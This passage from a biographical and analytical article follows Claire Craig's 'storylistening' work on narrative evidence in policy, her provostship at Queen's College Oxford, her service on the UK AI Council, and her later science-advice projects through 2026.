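Anticipation means widening the range of futures that people consider. Craig expected the exercise to turn up new ways of organising labour and new kinds of company, from both science fiction and what workers were already telling each other. She expected it to give officials questions and possibilities to consider alongside their other evidence as they planned how to govern AI in welfare or policing, but not to produce a policy.

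### Which stories deserve weight

There are a great many stories, and most are poor guides to anything, so Dillon and Craig (2022), in the British Academy commentary *Storylistening*, offer a test they call "metonymic legitimacy". In metonymy, one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the Crown" stands for the monarchy. A story passes the test if its particular details scale up to the general point that matters for the decision. They give Jane Austen's novels as an example of a model with limits, informative about the rules of middle-class social life but leaving out war and colonialism.

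Other safeguards concern procedure. In a post for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, Dillon and Craig (2022) write that experts should review the relevant stories systematically, including the less visible ones, and test what they find against other evidence. Dillon and Craig do not count looking at a single story as storylistening. The experts would use the usual methods of literary scholarship, such as close reading, literature reviews and peer review.

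This is sensible, but the test mostly names a judgement that an expert still has to make. Two scholars could disagree about whether a novel scales up, and the authors offer no agreed way to settle it. Some of their examples also rely on hindsight, such as the claim that Don DeLillo's novels of the 1990s anticipated the financial fragility that became obvious a decade later. That may be true, but an official in 1999 would have needed a reason to trust DeLillo over all the novelists who anticipated something else. A record of how often such readings turn out to be right would help much more than further examples.

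Siburt reviewed the book very favourably, calling it "both informative and inspirational" and writing that he had stopped every few pages to note down ideas. He did not ask whether the method improves decisions. The publisher's page also carries warm endorsements, including one from Tabitha Goldstaub, who headed the government's AI Council, on which Craig sat.

The audience at the Oxford talk was more critical. One questioner thought the framework "too static" because it treated stories as objects to collect, when people change them in the telling. Craig replied that this was partly a practical choice, since a government in a pandemic needs to use what already exists. She added that she and Dillon were starting to look at stories people create during public dialogues. Another questioner asked about the bias of publishers and studios towards whatever has sold before. Dillon answered that this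 is why the method needs experts, whose job is to know the films and books that did not reach a large audience. In a conference paper on science fiction and AI, Dillon (2022) also acknowledged two opposite kinds of sceptic, those who doubt that the method is robust enough and those who dislike seeing fiction reduced to its usefulness.

Scientists have a different worry, that letting stories inform decisions will make it easier to ignore science. Craig took this seriously in Oxford. She said that scientists had won their place beside decision-makers only in the past few decades, and that some feared losing it if other kinds of knowledge were included. She thought this was one reason why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had left out the humanities. The British Academy commentary reports that none of the 269 chapter authors of the panel's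 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming came from those subjects.

Craig and Dillon reply that scientific models are already fictions in one sense, because they simplify the world, and that stories help shape how scientists build and use them. They also argue that people may listen to science less if it leaves out things they can see are important. A minister who understands only the epidemiology of a vaccine may not understand why some parents refuse it. The argument is plausible, especially for questions about trust, but neither the commentary nor the talk includes a case in which adding narrative evidence led people to take the science more seriously.

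### Evidence on nuclear weapons and space

Craig and Dillon have since tried the method with Alex Tasker of the University of Bristol. *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) divides the uses of stories in policy into storytelling to persuade and storylistening to inform. A health department is storytelling when it publicises one patient's story to encourage vaccination, and storylistening when it studies the stories that hesitant parents share to learn what they fear. The paper appeared in the *LSE Public Policy Review* in February 2026. Its two examples are projects on nuclear policy and on the future uses of space, and it ends with a call for "plural, innovative and novel evidence", or PINE, in policymaking.

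The nuclear project was small. Its advisory board commissioned ten papers of no more than 1,500 words, each summarising what scholars knew about one area of literature (Tasker, Dillon and Craig, 2025). The papers' writers had a summary of interviews with seven practitioners to show them what mattered to people working on the subject. Researchers and practitioners then discussed the papers at a workshop.

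The space project had a closer link to government. The University of Bristol's record of the project, *Storylistening*, names the Government Office for Science, which Craig had once run, as the main policy "client". The Office wanted to know how government could use narrative evidence to manage uncertainty in science and technology policy. The plan included smaller case studies on nuclear weapons, AI and climate change. Seven scholars wrote longer papers on subjects including science fiction about terraforming (making other planets habitable) and comparisons of space to a frontier or an ocean. A workshop followed at the RAF Club in London in July 2024, and the team published its 55-page report, *Reading the Stars*, that November. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025), the work identified two main problem areas. One was political and covered sovereignty,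 defence and ownership. The other was public understanding and participation, including the protection of dark skies.

The projects also showed how easily informing can turn into persuading. Tasker and colleagues found that some scholars had trouble summarising stories without favouring their own politics. They doubted a literary scholar would find it easy to give equal treatment to Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia and the novels of Ayn Rand, which helped shape American libertarianism. A minister who receives such a summary sees only the stories someone else has chosen, so whether the summary informs or persuades depends heavily on how openly the scholar explains the choice.

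Nobody has yet shown that either project affected a decision. The clearest result Tasker and colleagues report is a change in what people discussed at a project event, where they talked at length about how networks of governments and other bodies might govern space. It may be too early to expect more from the space report, which is only two years old. The Treasury took three years to cite *Future Flooding* in a spending decision, even though that project had given it figures in pounds.

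## Provost of Queen's, the AI Council and later work, 2019 to 2026

In October 2018 The Queen's College, Oxford, chose Craig as its next head. She took office on 2 August 2019, succeeding Paul Madden, and was the first woman in the post. The University of Oxford noted that her arrival would coincide with the 40th anniversary of the College's admission of women.

### What a Provost does

The Provost is the head of Queen's, but the fellows (senior academics) govern the College. The College's *Appointment brief* (2024), written to recruit Craig's successor, describes the Provost as "first amongst equals". About half of the 80 or so fellows sit with the Provost on the Governing Body, which has the final say in all decisions. The Provost chairs its meetings and most committees, builds agreement on strategy, raises money from former students and decides some cases under the College's rules on conduct.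 A full-time Bursar manages the finances and a Senior Tutor oversees teaching. The brief refers to the post's "lack of executive control", and the College sought a successor skilled in persuasion and diplomacy.

The College is small. In 2024 it had about 400 undergraduates, 230 graduate students and 125 staff, and its income was about £14 million.

Craig had spent much of her career getting scientists and ministers to work together, so the job probably suited her. But a committee was responsible for what the College did in her time. In an interview the College published as she left, she said she had never come across another institution led by 40 people. She found Governing Body meetings more satisfying than any other event in the College calendar, though she called them "a bit of a rollercoaster".

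### The provostship, 2019 to 2025

The pandemic reached Oxford in Craig's first year as Provost. The College shut during the national lockdown of spring 2020, and she thought its main site might have been empty for the first time since its foundation in 1341. The Governing Body then decided to keep activities in person wherever the law allowed. Craig said the College had learned from the closure how much it relied on people meeting, especially in tutorials, where a tutor teaches a few students at a time. She gave no figures for infections or in-person teaching, so it is hard to judge how well the policy worked.

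While Craig was Provost, gifts from former students endowed five more fellowships. The income from an endowment pays for a post permanently, so the College depends less on fees and public money. Craig said this brought it closer to "full academic independence", which she thought recent events in the United States had shown to be important. In the College's *Academic year 2025/26*, her successor, Paul Johnson, told former students that it still needed to finish endowing its tutorial fellowships.

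Queen's began as a college for boys from the north-west of England, and under Craig it worked with schools there to reach able teenagers whose circumstances made them unlikely to get to a top university. In 2025 the Governing Body backed a second phase of this work in Cumbria and in Blackburn with Darwen. Johnson said the work had started in Craig's time and called it "excellent", but added that there was more to do to attract the region's most able students. Neither Johnson nor Craig reported how many pupils had applied or won places, which would be the best test. Craig also said that 22,000 schoolchildren from around the UK had entered the latest competition run by the Queen's Translation Exchange, the College's languages programme, which is a large number for a small college but measures participation rather than admissions.

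Craig judged the College to be "thriving" and in "excellent academic and social health". She believed that by many measures it had become one of Oxford's ten best colleges, but she dated that rise to "recent decades" and did not claim it as her own achievement. Johnson was just as warm about the people but more pessimistic about the buildings. The College could not use or redevelop its Florey Building, and he expected this to last for many years. It had been short of student rooms for some time, and much of the rest of the estate needed refurbishment. He hoped to buy two buildings with more than 100 rooms between them. Craig did not mention any of this in her interview. Both were addressing a readership that includes the College's donors, to whom a head of house would not list failures.

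An older version of Wikipedia's article on Craig dates the announcement that she would leave to January 2024. The College advertised the post that March. In October it named Paul Johnson, then director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. *IFS director Paul Johnson to become Queen's Provost* (2024), in the student newspaper Cherwell, reported that Craig had stepped down "earlier this year", probably confusing the announcement with her departure. She stayed until the summer of 2025, and the College's *Queen's announces pre-election of next Provost* gives the handover date as 2 August, six years to the day after she started.

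Queen's has since made her an Honorary Fellow, as has St John's College, Cambridge. She also has an honorary degree from the University of Bath.

### The AI Council

Queen's lets its Provost keep outside commitments that do not interfere with College business. One of Craig's was the AI Council, an independent expert committee that advised the UK government on AI from 2019 to 2023. The council came out of the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 package of support for the industry. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* listed 22 members and gave Craig's Royal Society title, because she had not yet moved to Oxford. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the CogX festival, chaired the council. The other members included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, executives from Mastercard and Ocado, several professors of computer science, and Mark Walport, whom Craig had served at the Government Office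 for Science.

The AI Council had no statutory powers. Under its terms of reference, members were volunteers who spoke for themselves and gave about two days a quarter. They could make recommendations, and the relevant department was supposed to reply by the next meeting.

The UK government's *AI Council* page lists three main areas of work: public understanding, skills, and safe and fair ways to share data. The work on public understanding included "tackling negative perceptions" so that businesses and the public would have more confidence in AI. This aim was awkward for Craig because the AI narratives report, which she co-wrote, had ruled out trying to control the stories people told, and participants in the Royal Society's workshops often had good reasons for their worries. A committee that aims to raise confidence may treat reasonable objections as an image problem.

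Craig missed the council's first meeting, in September 2019. Minutes from the AI Council (2019) show that members agreed to concentrate on data, skills, and "narrative and perception", and named leaders for the first two groups but not the third. Craig attended the December meeting, where the narratives group discussed sorting existing stories about AI into categories and identifying who told them and who had influence. The minutes record the group's view that "the narrator matters as much as the narrative". The group also looked at how people had talked about other technologies. This is close to Craig's work with Sarah Dillon, and Craig may well have suggested some of it, but the minutes do not record who did.

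By March 2020 the group was preparing a survey to collect the stories then in circulation, and the BBC had offered to categorise the results. The AI Council's *Covid-19* (2020) reports that the Council paused all three groups because of the pandemic and held weekly crisis meetings instead. The Council intended to restart them, but the government's list of the Council's reports has only three entries, none about narratives, so the part of its work that best matched Craig's expertise seems to have produced no published report.

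### The AI Roadmap

In June 2020, with Craig present, members of the AI Council agreed to write a common vision for AI in the UK and a plan for achieving it. The council published the result, the *AI Roadmap*, on 6 January 2021. The roadmap drew on the views of more than 100 other experts and made 16 recommendations in four groups.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research, development and innovation | Invest more public money over the long term; give the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, a presence across the UK; fund ambitious, high-risk projects |
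| Skills and diversity | Run a ten-year programme of advanced training; track diversity and act on the results; teach everyone the basics of AI and data |
| Data, infrastructure and public trust | Make data easier to use safely; lead on rules for governing data; let the public scrutinise automated decisions; seek a leading role in global governance |
| Adoption | Help businesses, start-ups and public bodies to use AI, and apply it to climate change, defence and health |

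Overall, the Council advised the government to "double down" on its recent investments and plan for the next 10 to 50 years. On trust, it wanted people to have a say in automated decision-making, and it warned that automating public services put the rights of the poorest and most vulnerable at particular risk. It suggested that independent ethics committees examine such projects.

The Roadmap made 16 recommendations covering most of government but left the hardest choices to others. The Council acknowledged that the government could not do everything at once and called for a National AI Strategy to set priorities. The government produced one quickly. AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) record that on 11 March the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told members about the government's commitment to publish a strategy that year, and it appeared in September. The government later said the Council had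 played a key role in developing the strategy. Although this was in a statement thanking departing members, where praise is normal, the timing supports the claim.

The Roadmap lists Craig alphabetically among the Council's 20 members and credits no part of the text to her. No other Council document singles her out, although she attended at least eight meetings.

None of the 16 recommendations concerned the danger that very capable AI systems might themselves pose. The Council turned to such systems after large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and have many uses, improved rapidly in 2022. It sent ministers a memo that December and followed it with a briefing written in April, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). The briefing called for, among other things, a national capability to test these models before deployment. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine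 learning at Cambridge, led the five-person subgroup that wrote it, which did not include Craig.

### The last meeting and what came after

Craig attended the Council's final meeting, on 21 June 2023. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), officials asked where the UK should concentrate its research on AI safety. Members wanted closer links between disciplines, better public understanding of AI and ways of weighing risks against opportunities. They also thought the UK should try to influence AI technologies before companies released them. In a separate discussion of regulation, they raised risks to democracy and the need to involve the public. The Council's rules kept speakers' names out of the minutes, so they do not show which points Craig made. She had argued for public engagement and work across disciplines for years, as had others at the meeting.

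The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) statement, published on 7 July, explained that members' terms were ending. This explains little, since the Council's rules allowed second terms and ministers could have appointed new members. Officials at the last meeting gave a better explanation, saying they wanted to consult a wider range of experts as issues arose, on other technologies as well as AI. The government invited all the Council's members to join this larger pool, but it is unclear whether Craig did. In October a minister still told Parliament that the department "will be establishing" the group, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

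Meanwhile the government had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce for research on AI safety. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with advisers from industry, academia and national security. It later became what is now the AI Security Institute. Unlike the Council, the Taskforce could hire researchers and test models itself. But its job was narrower, and it was not a substitute for a committee that also discussed schools, data and public opinion.

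Other advisory bodies have followed. In July 2025 the science and technology department, DSIT, advertised for members of a Responsible AI Advisory Panel to advise on the use of AI in public services (DSIT, 2025). In July 2026 the UK government announced a Prime Minister's AI taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 (*AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

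### Science advice in several languages

While still at Queen's, Craig also began working for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which brings together people who give, use or study science advice. Its secretariat is at the University of Auckland, and on its tenth anniversary it had more than 6,000 members in over 100 countries (INGSA, 2024). Craig is its Vice-President for Evidence and is leading the creation of a European chapter. The network already had chapters in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

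The chapter's pilot project was INCLUSIVE, a study of how language and culture affect science advice, which ran from January 2023 to June 2024. Craig led its advisory board, and Rokia Ballo, a doctoral student at University College London, coordinated the project. The Québec government and its research fund paid for it. The team first looked at gene editing and nuclear energy in Belgium, Norway, Poland and Switzerland, then at advice on food safety in a wider group of countries. It commissioned three reviews of published research, interviewed eight people and held three workshops and roundtables.

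INGSA's *INCLUSIVE project final report* (2024) argues that the choice of language affects which evidence advisers find and which experts they invite. Much practical knowledge appears only in local languages, so English searches will miss it. Some important terms also translate badly. Risk assessors multiply hazard by exposure, but one participant said Polish had no simple word for "hazard". A Dutch speaker avoided the literal translation of "collaboration" because it was the word for helping the Germans in the Second World War.

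Some practitioners found that when English was the common language but nobody's mother tongue, people slowed down and checked that they understood each other. This advantage disappears when native speakers join in and use irony and hints. The project suggested that some advisory systems might need translators with scientific training, just as the European Union has translators with legal training.

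It also considered AI translation, which advisers were already using widely. It gave the example of the Virginia health department's website, which in 2021 told Spanish speakers that the Covid-19 vaccine was "not necessary" when the English text said "not required", reportedly because a contractor had used Google Translate. The team warned that AI tools could repeat existing biases in academic publishing, but accepted that the technology was changing too fast for its comments to last. Translation software has improved greatly since 2021, but somebody who knows the policy still has to check that a fluent translation gives the right advice.

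The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the team did not always check it. They quote one participant who said Polish translations are "20 - 30 times longer" but presumably meant per cent. The team did acknowledge the limits of their subject, reporting that many practitioners had less trouble with translation than with politics, culture and the way people framed a problem. A small country that relies on foreign experts, for example, may get perfectly translated advice that does not fit its circumstances.

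### Durham, 2026

From October to December 2026 Craig held a fellowship at Durham University's Institute of Advanced Study and was based at Stephenson College. The university says she planned to develop storylistening further and apply it to fairness between generations, where the people most affected by a decision may not have been born yet. The abstracts for her two talks are the best guide to her recent views.

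The first was a seminar on 19 October. The abstract in Durham University's *The cases for plural, innovative and novel evidence to inform public reasoning* (2026) argues that governments tend to turn first to scientific and numerical evidence. Craig thinks this is better than using no evidence, but "far from sufficient" and sometimes counter-productive. She wanted to discuss what would make the use of narrative evidence "inevitable and endemic". The abstract also invites suggestions about where such work might catch on fastest, and gives life underground as one possibility.

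Her public lecture on 23 November was about science advice in general. In the abstract for Durham University's *Following the science* (2026), she doubts that voters ever simply accepted what a few respected scientists told a minister, and says that if they did, they no longer do, partly because of populism, misinformation and distrust of elites. Her 2018 book concentrated on the decision-maker. The lecture still covered what to tell a minister under pressure, but it was also for citizens who want to examine the evidence themselves.

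Craig has said little about AI in public since 2025. Both Durham abstracts mention it in a list with Covid, climate change and badger culling, and the second also refers to the "unintended consequences of emerging technologies". She came closest to giving a view on the technology industry in her leaving interview at Queen's, when the College asked her to recommend a book. She chose Naomi Alderman's *The Future*, a novel in which conspirators convince the heads of the big technology companies that the world has ended. The executives retreat to an island, and the conspirators take over the companies and run them for the public good.
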